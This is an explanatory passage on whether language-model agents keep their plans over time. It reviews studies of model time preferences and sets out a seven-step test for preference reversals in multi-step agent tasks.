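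A language model's answers about money are also hard to interpret because the model never receives the money or waits for it, whereas Halevy paid the students. Its answers may repeat what people write about saving and spending. Training that discounts rewards for each token teaches a model to finish sooner, but doesn't necessarily change its answers about money.

Mazeika and colleagues found some evidence on the other side. They first estimated how much models valued various outcomes from forced choices, then asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60 per cent of the time. The researchers also described 20 situations in which either of two starting points could lead to either of two outcomes, with set probabilities. In larger models, the value of a starting point was closer to what its possible outcomes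 would justify. This pattern disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities instead.

So stated preferences carry some information about what a model will do, and larger models value a situation at least partly for what it leads to, as backward planning requires. But neither test requires the model to form a plan and face the decision again later. Rios-Sialer and colleagues leave multi-turn tasks, and agents in particular, for future work.

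### A test for plan-keeping

The following test adapts Halevy's design to an agent that works in many steps. It requires a simulated task with no chance events, in which the agent earns points.

1. **Tell the agent everything at the start.** It should know every payment and when it is due, so that nothing it meets later is news. Run one version without instructions about timing and another that tells the agent to maximise its total points. An agent that changes its plan in the second version has made a mistake by the standard it was given, whatever its time preferences are.

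2. **Choose delays that could reveal a reversal.** A few questions in one sitting give a rough discount rate, measured in steps of the task. Suppose $k$ is 0.02 per step. If the agent chooses between 100 points at step 50 and a larger sum at step 51, an agent that restarts its curve will break its plan only if the larger sum is between 101 and 102. If the larger sum comes at step 100 instead, any amount between 150 and 200 will do. Delays of about $1/k$ are a good starting point. A test with much shorter delays can easily pass an inconsistent agent.

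3. **Use three groups of runs.** Ask the first group at step 0 which payment it plans to take. Ask the second group only at step 50, when the earlier payment is due. Ask the third group at both times, and leave its stated plan in its notes. The first group should also choose between 100 points now and the larger sum 50 steps later, which supplies the answer to question A.

4. **Balance the wording.** Use both orders, two sets of labels and several descriptions, in equal numbers for each group. Report the results for each order separately. If order decides most answers at a given sum, discard that sum, because there is no preference there to test.

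5. **Let the steps pass.** The agent should do real work between the plan and the choice, since a prompt that merely announces step 50 leaves out the history an agent would have. After it chooses, ask it to state the sums and dates. Report the runs where it gets them wrong separately, because forgetting can look like a preference reversal.

6. **Compare shares of answers, not single answers.** A model's answers vary from run to run. An agent that picks the later payment half the time at both dates will contradict its own plan in about half of all runs, although its preference has not moved. Suppose 70 per cent of 200 runs in the first group plan to wait, and 45 per cent of 200 runs in the second group do wait. The difference is 25 points, with a margin of error of about 9, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

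7. **Make inconsistency costly.** Charge 5 points at step 0 for the right to pay 100 points at step 50 and receive 180 at step 100. With $k = 0.02$, an agent that replans naively pays the fee, because the whole deal is worth −5 − 50 + 60 = 5 to it. At step 50 it drops out, because 180 points are then worth only 90. An agent that pays the fee and drops out without learning anything new has lost points for nothing, and the tester can see this without knowing its discount function.

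An agent that declines the deal in the last step may be consistent, or it may have foreseen that it would drop out. An evaluator can find out which by offering the same deal with a contract that makes the second payment compulsory and seeing whether the agent now accepts.

The third group matters most for deployment. If the second group abandons the plan and the third keeps it, the agent is consistent only because it can read what it wrote earlier. Many agents shorten or summarise their notes during long tasks, so the designer should repeat the test with the notes shortened in the same way.
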